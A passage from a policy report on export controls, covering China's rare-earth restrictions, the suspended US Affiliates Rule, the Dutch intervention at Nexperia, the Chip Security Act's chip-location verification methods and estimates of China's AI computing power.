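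Haste could increase diversion here. If the limits take effect before enough dysprosium and terbium is available elsewhere, a defence contractor will have to choose between delivering late and buying from a supplier who does little to check the metal's origin. Someone could relabel Chinese metal as Vietnamese or Australian, and the sale would break both Chinese and US rules. A stockpile bought in advance would reduce the temptation. But China's ban on military users presumably covers a Pentagon stockpile too, so the Pentagon would have to buy from the same few suppliers outside China, which would push prices up further.

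### Thorium, uranium and know-how

Building refineries quickly could also spread nuclear material. Monazite, one of the main rare-earth ores, contains thorium and usually some uranium, and a plant that extracts the rare earths leaves both behind in more concentrated form. Local communities have resisted the radioactive waste that Lynas's operations produce.

Thorium cannot power a bomb by itself. A reactor has to convert it into uranium-233, which a separate chemical plant then has to extract. A government able to do this could probably build a bomb more easily with ordinary uranium. By-product uranium is a more realistic concern, because it could give a country a small domestic source outside the mines that inspectors usually watch. It would still have to be enriched or put through a reactor before it could be used in a weapon.

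The evidence for this risk is thin, and the argument rests mostly on chemistry. The argument would be stronger if a plant had lost track of its uranium, or if a government had licensed a plant without deciding who would account for the residues. Rushed permits make that licensing mistake more likely. The more immediate danger is probably poor storage of radioactive waste, which harms people living nearby but is not a proliferation risk.

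Knowledge of how to process rare earths is harder to contain. Refiners separate the elements by solvent extraction, in which a liquid takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbours. Because the elements are so alike, refiners must repeat this many times. Chemists use the same general method to purify uranium. A new rare-earth industry therefore trains people and buys equipment with some nuclear use, though most of the countries now building refineries either have nuclear weapons or accept international inspections.

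China's October controls on know-how applied to teaching, joint research, consulting and employment as well as the sale of technology, whether the foreigner receiving the knowledge was inside or outside China. A Chinese engineer who took a job at a refinery in Malaysia could have needed a licence. The broad definition makes sense if the aim is to protect a lead in refining, because much of the skill lies in running the process, and people take that skill with them when they leave. But the controls would be very difficult to enforce against someone who has already left the country.

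The capability most likely to proliferate, in the sense used for chips, is the ability to make heat-resistant magnets for missiles and aircraft without Chinese permission. China's licensing requirements have encouraged other countries to acquire it, much as American controls created a market for Chinese lithography. The United States, Japan and Australia had reasons to build this industry before 2025, but cheap Chinese supply put Molycorp out of business in 2015.

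## The Affiliates Rule and the Dutch seizure of Nexperia

China published its October 2025 rare-earth notices ten days after the US Affiliates Rule extended Entity List restrictions to companies that the list did not name. In those ten days, the Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, and China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Some carmakers then ran short of chips that cost a few cents each. Most of the harm came from retaliation, in which one government answers another's measure with its own, and from disruption, in which lawful buyers lose their supply. Both episodes offer much less evidence about diversion.

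### Restrictions that follow ownership

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the Affiliates Rule into effect on 29 September 2025. Until then, the Entity List covered a listed company and its branches in the same country, but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed Chinese firm could set up a subsidiary in Malaysia, and an American exporter could sell to it as if the parent were not on the list, unless the exporter knew the goods were for the parent. If BIS listed the subsidiary, the parent could set up another. *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (BIS, 2025) calls this "a significant loophole".

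The rule published in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, automatically extends the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which their combined stake is at least 50%. Suppose listed company A owns 30% of a distributor in Singapore and listed company B owns 25%. Together they own 55%, so an exporter needs the same licence to supply the distributor as to supply its owners. If A and B face different restrictions, the stricter set applies.

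The restrictions also apply further down the ownership chain. If the distributor owns half of a warehouse company, that company is restricted too, although A and B's combined interest in it is only 55% × 50% = 27.5%. BIS checks each link separately and does not multiply the percentages.

| Company | Owners | Share that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor | A 30%, B 25%, others 45% | 55% | Same restrictions as A and B |
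| Warehouse company | Distributor 50%, others 50% | 50% | Same restrictions as the distributor |
| Distributor after B sells some shares | A 30%, B 15%, others 55% | 45% | A warning sign for sellers |

As the last row shows, B can free both the distributor and the warehouse company from the automatic restrictions by selling 10% of the distributor to a friendly investor who is not on the list. BIS told sellers to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign and asked the public whether the threshold should be lower than 50%. No ownership threshold would catch a front company with no formal link to the listed buyer, and Huawei apparently obtained its dies through such a company, Sophgo.

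### Finding the owners at short notice

Before the rule, an exporter could compare a customer's name with the government's screening list. Under the rule, the list no longer named every restricted company, so the exporter also had to find out who owned the customer. If it knew that a listed company held a stake but not how large the stake was, it had to determine the size, find an exemption or apply for a licence. Liability was strict, so an exporter could face a penalty even for an honest mistake.

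BIS acknowledged that ownership records are hard to get in some countries, but argued that exporters already had the procedures and could buy the data because the Treasury Department had used the same 50% test in its sanctions for years. This is partly fair, but the Treasury and BIS restrict different companies, so an exporter still had to trace the owners of many customers it had never needed to investigate. The law firm Fenwick says the immediate start was difficult for businesses that could not readily get ownership information.

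BIS issued a temporary licence of about 60 days, but only for sales to allied and partner countries and for joint ventures with companies based in the United States or those countries. The published rule gives two expiry dates for the licence, 28 November and 1 December 2025, which suggests BIS drafted the rule in a hurry.

BIS later estimated that suspending the rule for a year would save 245 licence applications. That number is a poor measure of the rule's effect, because most exporters who find that a customer has a listed owner will probably expect a refusal and drop the sale without applying. It also leaves out the work of checking customers who turn out to have no listed owner.

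### Six weeks in force

China announced its rare-earth notices on 9 October. On 30 October the US Treasury Secretary, rather than BIS, announced in a television interview that the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule, according to ArentFox Schiff. The suspension began on 10 November, six weeks after the rule took effect. According to Squire Patton Boggs, China suspended its October controls in exchange.

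Freshfields, another law firm, points out that the suspension applies to affiliates of every listed company, not just Chinese ones. Exporters could therefore also resume sales to the unlisted subsidiaries of Russian companies on the Entity List, unless Treasury sanctions or another control blocked those sales.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026, but the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, when China's own suspension ends. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that the two governments formalised the extension before an expected meeting between Trump and Xi. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable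 entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reported that China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations and of measures against 11 others.

BIS received 29 public comments on the Affiliates Rule but did not consider them when it issued either suspension. It says it will consider them in later rules. By January, more than 15 months will have passed since BIS first issued the rule, giving exporters time to trace their customers' owners and listed companies time to sell their stakes down to 49%.

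### A safeguard as a bargaining chip

Critics of the suspension can point to BIS's own reasoning. In September 2025 BIS concluded that the old standard did not adequately protect national security. In November it restored that standard, trading away a safeguard against diversion without offering any evidence that the risk had fallen. It said only that it would keep evaluating the matter.

The suspension may already have affected licensing. BIS approved Nvidia's H200 sales to China while the Affiliates Rule was suspended. One approved buyer, New Matrix, had owners with ties to a private equity fund on the Entity List. If the fund had owned half of New Matrix and the rule had been in force, New Matrix would have come under the fund's restrictions and would not have qualified. But nobody has reported whether the fund held a stake or how large it was.

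Supporters of the exchange can reply that a rule which halts mineral supply does more harm than it prevents. The magnet shortage had already stopped production at some carmakers that spring, while the Affiliates Rule would have closed only one of several routes to restricted goods. By that reasoning, the exchange was probably sensible in the short run.

The longer-term harm is that China has seen the United States withdraw a control within weeks of a threat to its mineral supply. Washington can draw a similar lesson, since Beijing also withdrew its October notices. Both sides kept their older measures, so the exchange left them roughly where they had been in late September, except that each now knew the other would bargain over security rules. Chinese experts quoted by Ma urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage, though Beijing had used its own restrictions the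 same way.

It is also uncertain how far the Affiliates Rule caused the Chinese notices. Ten days is very little time to draft detailed controls on materials, equipment and know-how, so MOFCOM had probably prepared them earlier. It may have planned to publish them before the Trump–Xi meeting regardless.

### The Dutch order and the Chinese block

Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Nexperia grew out of the chip division of Philips, the Dutch electronics company. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule automatically applied to Nexperia.

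On 30 September 2025, a day after the Affiliates Rule took effect, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law that protects the supply of essential goods. According to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026), the aim was to prevent Nexperia from moving operations to China. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), the minister said he had acted because of the chief executive's conduct and to protect Dutch and European supply.

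Nexperia's other directors separately asked the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's Enterprise Chamber, which hears disputes about how companies are run, to investigate. In October the chamber suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. The Dutch state joined the case in support of the directors, but the court says the minister's order played no role in its decision to investigate.

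"Seizure" is a loose description. A Wingtech subsidiary still owns the shares but has lost its majority of the votes, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. But an owner who can't choose the management or direct the company has lost most of what makes ownership valuable. China treated the intervention as hostile, and on 4 October MOFCOM barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting finished chips.

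### Why cheap chips stopped car factories

Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other simple parts that control electric current in a car's lights, windows and airbags. These parts are far below any threshold in the AI chip rules. Nexperia sent about 70% of its chips to China for packaging, in which a factory cuts up the finished wafer and encases each chip so that it can go on a circuit board. A Chinese export ban could therefore make German-made diodes unavailable in Germany.

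Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico in late October. It later estimated that the chip shortage would reduce its operating profit for the year by about 150 billion yen ($1 billion). *Dutch court orders investigation into China-owned Nexperia* (Hamel, 2026) said the standoff threatened to hobble carmakers that rely on Nexperia.

A hypothetical example shows how such small parts can halt car production. Suppose a $30,000 car contains 500 Nexperia parts at four cents each, or $20 in total. The carmaker holds four weeks' stock and needs 12 weeks to test and approve a replacement. If deliveries stop, it loses eight weeks of production. Offering ten times the price for the parts would add only $180 to the cost of each car, but it would not shorten the tests.

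Low prices also make this concentration more likely. A supplier that earns a fraction of a cent on each part has little reason to keep a spare packaging plant in another country, and buyers rarely ask which plants a four-cent part has passed through. Market shares can hide this concentration. Many companies sell diodes, so the market may look competitive on the index Akimitsu uses for chips, but a carmaker that has approved only one company's part depends on every plant that company uses.

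A shortage of AI chips does damage more slowly than a shortage of car chips. A cloud company that can't buy new Nvidia processors can keep running the ones it has, but a carmaker can't deliver a car without its window controls.

The shortage eased after China began exempting chips for civilian use in November 2025. On 19 November the minister suspended his order. Nexperia must still tell him about any transfer of production resources or knowledge between its sites, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. In February 2026, *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe, keeps interim controls in place* (Vimal, 2026) found no suggestion of a new shortage. The following month, *Europe's chip crisis*, by the law firm CMS (2026), reported that carmakers had found solutions but still described the industry as grappling with a lack of chips.

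### A company in two parts

Nexperia's problems continued after the order was suspended. In its February ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal said a rift between the company's Chinese divisions and those in Europe and Southeast Asia had "severely disrupted" production. It ordered a formal investigation and kept Zhang suspended. It also found indications that he had changed the company's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions" without consulting colleagues, restricted the powers of European managers and stopped honouring agreements with the ministry. These indications are grounds for an investigation but not yet findings of mismanagement.

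Both sides have since sued. In May, Wingtech asked a court in Dongguan, the Chinese city where Nexperia has its main packaging plant, for 8 billion yuan in compensation and the restoration of its control over Nexperia. The court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets in August. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others for allegedly building a competing supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech dismisses the allegations as one-sided assertions (Global Times, 2026, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*).

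On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan within seven days. In one, Wingtech sought all of Nexperia's shares free of charge if the Dutch investigation continued. Fines for disobeying the ruling could reach €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, as Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports. A company operating in both countries may be unable to obey both courts.

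The ruling also lets the court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia look for new investors. Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and only a minority stake in the rest. The officials deny that they are currently preparing to sell a majority stake or divide the company. In a statement published by Evertiq, they said that returning control to Wingtech would create serious risks "given export controls and other policies".

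The Affiliates Rule may be one of those controls. It depends on who owns a company, not on who votes the shares, so Nexperia would probably come under Entity List restrictions again if the suspension ends in January, even with Zhang gone. Nexperia could ask BIS for an exclusion. Reducing Wingtech's stake below half would also remove the automatic restriction, provided other companies on the Entity List didn't hold enough shares to bring the combined stake back to half.

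### Haste, retaliation and diversion

The Affiliates Rule took effect so quickly that exporters were still investigating their customers when they already had to comply. Six months' notice would have made compliance easier, but it would also have let listed companies rearrange their shareholdings before the rule applied. BIS could have avoided part of this problem by immediately blocking sales to newly created subsidiaries while giving exporters a longer and broader temporary licence for existing customers.

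The Dutch minister had a better case for moving quickly. If Zhang was already shifting control away from Europe, as the court's preliminary findings suggest, a public consultation would have given him time to finish. The reference to "upcoming sanctions" suggests that advance warning of American restrictions helped start the trouble. But the government used a law meant to protect supply without first securing packaging capacity, and supply failed. Nexperia is now adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers, but this would have been far more useful before the order.

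The intervention may also have sped up the separation it was meant to prevent. The court-appointed officials say Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, which are in effect separate from the rest of the group. If Nexperia's allegations are right, China has gained a more independent supply chain for these chips, with new production outside Dutch control. That production would have little military importance because the chips are ordinary. Zhang might have moved more of the company to China if he had stayed in charge, so it is unclear whether the order made the outcome worse.

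A slower measure could also have provoked retaliation. China could retaliate because it controlled minerals and a packaging plant, and a long consultation would not have changed that. Advance notice can reduce the harm from retaliation by giving carmakers time to approve second suppliers and build up stocks. It also gives the two governments time to bargain before either stops shipments.

Neither episode shows that hasty measures caused more controlled goods to reach forbidden users. BIS based the Affiliates Rule on its experience of listed companies creating new ones, but it published no count of the goods those new companies obtained. Retaliation could still lead to diversion indirectly. China's threat to mineral supply led the United States to suspend the rule, so unlisted subsidiaries can again buy American goods that their parents cannot. Some of those goods may then reach the parents,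 but no one has published an estimate of how many.

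## The Chip Security Act and checking where chips are

Investigators usually learn of diversion long after the goods have gone. In October 2026 American authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over an alleged scheme to send servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) note in *5G CATS* that investigators reconstructed this case and others like it from shipping and payment records, months or years later. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to check on advanced chips after they leave the United States.

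### What the bill would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The committee's version would give the Commerce Secretary one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced chip exported or passed on abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a country of concern, such as China.

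The term suggests a device inside the chip, but an inspection also counts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the original bill, allowed any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism without giving examples. The committee's version added a menu of about four options. The bill's sponsor, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set them out as follows when he offered the bill as an addition to the annual defence bill in June:

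- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that controls them or from another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
- location checks that time a signal between the chip and a trusted server
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

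*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that one of these is enough and that Commerce decides which. The June text also lets Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could accept a written statement from Microsoft and demand inspections from a new reseller in Malaysia. The bill would therefore guarantee some check on every chip, but the quality of the check would depend on Commerce.

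Huizenga's June text is weaker than the committee's in two places. The committee's text required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text requires it only as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations. The committee's text also required companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be. The June text makes that duty optional, and without it a company could withhold a failed check from BIS.

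The June text covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, so gaming cards, which the Earthmade shipments allegedly included, would need no mechanism. The bill doesn't direct Commerce to require a "kill switch" that disables a diverted chip, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Commerce could waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and that its other export powers could not deal with foreign rivals' chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

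Congress has not yet passed the bill. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signalled his support for attaching it to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed. The negotiated text came out on 8 December. It contains the Chip Security Act and two related bills, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), which relays reports from the South China Morning Post and Bloomberg. One of the related bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other deals with chipmaking equipment.

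The House Rules Committee was due to consider the text on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law in some form, though negotiators may have changed its details again.

### Timing a signal

If Commerce chose location checks, a trusted "landmark" server in a known place would send each chip a new random number. The chip would sign the number with a secret key that no other chip has and send it back, so nobody could prepare the reply in advance and no other chip could answer in its place. The server would then measure how long the reply took.

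Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A signal that returns within 5 milliseconds has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server:

5 ms × 300 km per ms ÷ 2 = 750 km

Light in optical fibre travels at only about two-thirds of that speed, so the chip is probably within 500 kilometres. The higher speed gives the safer limit because no cable or radio signal can travel faster. The table shows approximate straight-line distances from a server in Singapore and the shortest possible reply times.

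| Chip's location | Distance | At the speed of light | Through fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 20 km | 0.1 ms | 0.2 ms |
| Jakarta, Indonesia | 900 km | 6 ms | 9 ms |
| Bangkok, Thailand | 1,430 km | 9.5 ms | 14 ms |
| Hainan Island, China | 1,970 km | 13 ms | 20 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 17 ms | 26 ms |

Hainan is the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, and the mainland coast is farther away. A reply within 5 milliseconds therefore rules out mainland China by a wide margin. A limit of 12 milliseconds would still rule it out and would let one server in Singapore cover Jakarta as well. Bangkok would need a closer server.

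A slow reply proves much less, because network traffic, an indirect cable route or a busy computer can delay an honest reply. In the simulations by Rajaraman and colleagues, honest replies over an ordinary 5G mobile network took between about 27 and 57 milliseconds. Data centres have faster connections, but the example shows how much delay can vary. A reply after 27 milliseconds is consistent with any distance up to 4,050 kilometres, so the chip could be next door to the server or in Shenzhen. A slow reply is a reason to test again or send someone to look, but it is not evidence of smuggling.

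The method also works less well near China. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would have to require a reply in under a millisecond to rule out a chip in China. Hong Kong borders Shenzhen, so timing could hardly distinguish the two. Timing also can't show who is using a chip, so an H100 in Johor that a Chinese company rents would pass every test.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that researchers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The upper estimate for the servers is about the price of 25 of the Anhui dealer's B200 racks.

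A skilled and well-funded owner could try to falsify the test's result by interfering with the network or the servers. Registering every chip to a declared site and placing more servers near risky borders would make this harder. Rajaraman and colleagues propose much tighter timing, using a radio built into the chip's package, but they have tested this design only in simulation. Ansari argues that such mechanisms should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, because no hardware can be tamper-proof.

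A more ordinary weakness is that a chip can respond to a location check only when someone has installed it, switched it on and connected it. If smugglers diverted servers to China during shipping, the chips would never send a suspicious response, but the expected responses would be missing. The replicas in the Super Micro case did not work, so they could not have signed any responses. If BIS had expected responses from Company-1's servers, it might have noticed within weeks that none had arrived.

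Chips owned by honest buyers can also fail to respond to a location check. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong warehouses would not respond, and neither would chips waiting for a Malaysian data centre to get its power supply. Treating every failure to respond as a violation would punish these owners, but ignoring such failures would mean missing most smuggling. The committee's version reasonably required a report after allowing time for repairs.

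### Inspections, video and Nvidia's software

An on-site inspector can find things that no signal shows. The inspector compares serial numbers with a list, checks the labels for tampering, and tests whether the machines work, because a replica can carry a genuine-looking label. The indictment in the Super Micro case also alleges that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend also checking the identity of the people present.

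An inspector can detect missing chips without counting every chip. Suppose a company has bought 136,000 chips, as Megaspeed had, and 50,000 are missing. An inspector who asks to see ten chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 99% chance of picking at least one missing chip, because the chance that all ten are present is (86,000 ÷ 136,000)^10, or about 1%. If only 1% of the chips were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance of picking a missing one.

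Both calculations assume a complete list of purchases, which Nvidia apparently lacked for Megaspeed. A central register of serial numbers would provide one if it also covered resales abroad, but foreign resellers and governments would have to cooperate.

Remote video costs less than on-site inspection because nobody has to travel. An auditor can watch through fixed cameras, or direct an employee with a handheld camera to open a particular rack and show a serial number. Video can reveal an empty office, such as New Matrix's, as easily as a visit could. But the company controls the premises and may control the camera, and software can now generate convincing fake video in real time. Unpredictable instructions and a video connection that the auditor controls make deception harder. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as moderately effective and on-site inspection as highly effective.

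They also suggest asking an owner to send in a few randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours, for example to an American embassy. Data centres already replace faulty chips, about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia processors, so removing a few more would not disrupt them much. But the embassy would need secure storage and staff who could tell a real chip from a replica.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is easier to introduce than any of these. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips across data centres. It can indicate which country the chips are in, but Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A year later Huang was more definite and told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed it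 "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling".

However, Rajaraman and colleagues point out that customers choose whether to install the software and can switch it off. It could help an honest company notice that an employee or a subsidiary had moved some of its servers. But Company-1's executives, who allegedly took part in the scheme, would not have installed it. Nvidia could make the software more useful by refusing repairs or updates to customers who do not run it, although smugglers' customers already do without Nvidia's support.

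| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Missing chips, replicas, unsuitable premises | Removal after the visit, remote users | Highest, mainly staff and travel |
| Remote video | Missing chips, empty premises | Good replicas and well-faked video | Lower, mainly staff time |
| Signal timing | Running chips that can't prove they are near their approved site | Chips in transit or storage, remote users | Up to $12.5 million a year, after development |
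| Fleet Intelligence | The country of chips whose owner runs it | Owners who refuse it or switch it off | Probably low, because it is only software |

The methods work best together. BIS could time chips' signals continuously, ask for video when a chip responds slowly or not at all, and visit only if the video leaves doubts. Avellar and Grunewald recommend this order because checking honest buyers this way takes the least labour.

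### Who would do the checking

BIS could not inspect every buyer itself. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in the 2027 financial year, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave it short of resources. The requested budget is about a tenth of what Megaspeed alone paid for Nvidia chips, and it has to cover licensing and enforcement for every other dual-use product too. BIS also relies on outdated technology. The roughly 90 enforcement officers it hired in 2026 will help, but they have to investigate violations inside the United States as well.

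The bill would add few government staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would require ten more BIS employees, at $240,000 each a year, and cost $12 million through 2031. They would write the regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. The estimate does not include a new corps of inspectors abroad, so if Commerce chose inspections from the available options, exporters or outside auditors would have to carry out most of them.

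Outside auditors would be a good solution if BIS accredited them, but no accreditation system exists yet. An auditor that Super Micro hires and can replace also has a reason not to look too closely at Super Micro's largest customers. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself and charging exporters a fee.

Written statements are the cheapest option and the easiest to abuse. The June text accepts them from American companies that keep continuous control of the chips, including repair and disposal. That would suit a large American cloud company, which has other business to lose if it lies, but accepting a statement from a new company with a single large order and no other business would be a mistake.

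### The dispute over the deadline

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put it in writing. Newsroom America takes both statements from MIT Technology Review, which got no response from Nvidia.

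Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since the association's members sell the chips and Foster wants his bill to pass. But their accounts are compatible, because a company can know how to build a location check without having tested it on hundreds of thousands of chips in other people's data centres. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own work on Blackwells make it hard to call such checks "infeasible", though "untested" is fair at that scale. The objection also applies only to signal timing, and Commerce could satisfy the bill by having auditors count the chips, which requires no new technology.

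Privacy and security concerns are more serious. A signal-timing check reveals to the server where a chip is and when it is running, but not necessarily what it is computing. A foreign government may still dislike American companies knowing where its data centres are. The firmware could also contain a flaw that lets attackers into every chip that runs it. Under the June text, Commerce must not meaningfully undermine the chips' cybersecurity and must explain how the rules would work in countries with strict data laws. Foreign buyers who do not trust an American promise could ask to inspect the code, which would take time to arrange.

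If buyers distrust the checks enough to choose Huawei's chips, the United States would lose both the sale and the information the checks would have provided. Supporters offer buyers an incentive to accept the checks. The original bill said that reliable detection of smuggling would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more partners. A Malaysian data centre might readily accept the checks if they meant a faster licence.

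Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, makes the opposite complaint, that the deadlines are far too long. The 2025 bill required mechanisms within 180 days, and the committee doubled that to a year. Improved mechanisms could take four years, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and two more to require them. The committee also changed "shall" to "may", so Commerce would not have to require them at all. Rehman suspects industry pressure caused the changes.

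The six-month delay could matter a great deal. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought about 280,000 chips into China in 2025, or roughly 140,000 every six months. A mechanism would not have stopped all of them, but stopping even a fifth would have kept out 28,000 chips in half a year. But if BIS orders firmware in a hurry and it is faulty, honest buyers' chips could fail their tests, and a check that often gives false alarms will soon be ignored.

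The June text sets aside much of the year for consultation. Commerce would have up to 210 days to report to Congress, 270 to propose regulations and 365 to issue them. It could require inspections in the first month and checks based on signal timing later. Rehman also wants inspections at random or at very short notice, because "periodic" visits give a company time to prepare. The alleged use of replicas in the Super Micro case supports this.

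### What can start at once

BIS could add several safeguards even to a measure that takes effect on publication. It can require exporters to submit serial numbers and delivery addresses with each shipment, and to get the buyer's written consent to checks. It can ask for a video tour before approving a new customer. Where the local government agrees, it can also visit a few of the largest buyers at short notice, as officials did with Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025. These steps need staff and telephone calls but no new technology. BIS could have added any of them to the H20 ban or the January 2026 easing without much difficulty.

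Signal timing probably needs several months to a year, because Nvidia has to finish and test the firmware and someone has to install the servers. Accrediting auditors and building a register that follows chips through resale would take about as long, and both depend on other governments. Stronger hardware would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that circuits to meter a chip's use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so a government that waited for such hardware would not act until the 2030s.

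BIS can already require location checks in some countries. Its November 2026 rule requires licences for most sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, and BIS can attach conditions to those licences. It could require serial-number lists and video checks now, and add signal timing when the firmware is ready. The Chip Security Act would matter most for countries outside those five, because its requirement would apply to exports to any foreign country.

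## Effects on China's computing power, its chip industry and foreign suppliers

Mandatory location checks on every exported chip would show BIS roughly how many had reached China. Without them, analysts have to estimate how much computing power China has under the controls. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. This includes chips in China and chips abroad that Chinese companies rent, converted to H100e by their 8-bit operations per second.

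| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range | Share of total | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% | Sellers' filings and sales data |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% | Simulation from reported cases |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% | Company reports and production data |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% | Simulation from known data centres abroad |

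The range for the total is probably too wide, because it runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends, and all four estimates are unlikely to be too high or too low at once. Nick Corvino, a colleague at ChinaTalk, worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese AI models need and also reached about 2.8 million, and the two compared results only after both had finished. The estimates are so uncertain that the close match is partly luck, and ChinaTalk claims to be right only to within a factor of ten.

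Remote access is the largest source and the least certain. The biggest unknown is a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and ChinaTalk also had to guess how many undiscovered data centres there are. The four major American cloud companies would not tell it what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for training large models, because data takes time to travel. But a company that rents one large cluster can train a model entirely inside it, and only the code, data and finished model have to cross the border.

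### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk estimates China's total at about 16% of the 17.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in the world at the end of 2025. Most of the difference arises because ChinaTalk includes rented chips, while Epoch counts chips by location, so a chip that ByteDance rents in Johor counts as Malaysian. Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's total falls to about 1.8 million H100e, or just under 11% of the world's.

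Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's computing power. The share is 52% in ChinaTalk's figures. Epoch estimates that there are about 2 million H100e inside China, a third of them smuggled. If Grunewald started from that estimate, "almost half" would mean about 600,000 H100e of rented chips, the bottom of ChinaTalk's range. The three sources therefore roughly agree about the chips inside China and disagree mainly about how many chips China rents.

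One rough check is an official figure for China's AI computing power, 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, which a reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article attributed to a government speech. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) An H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops with 16-bit values, so the figure equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, or half that if it refers to 8-bit ones.

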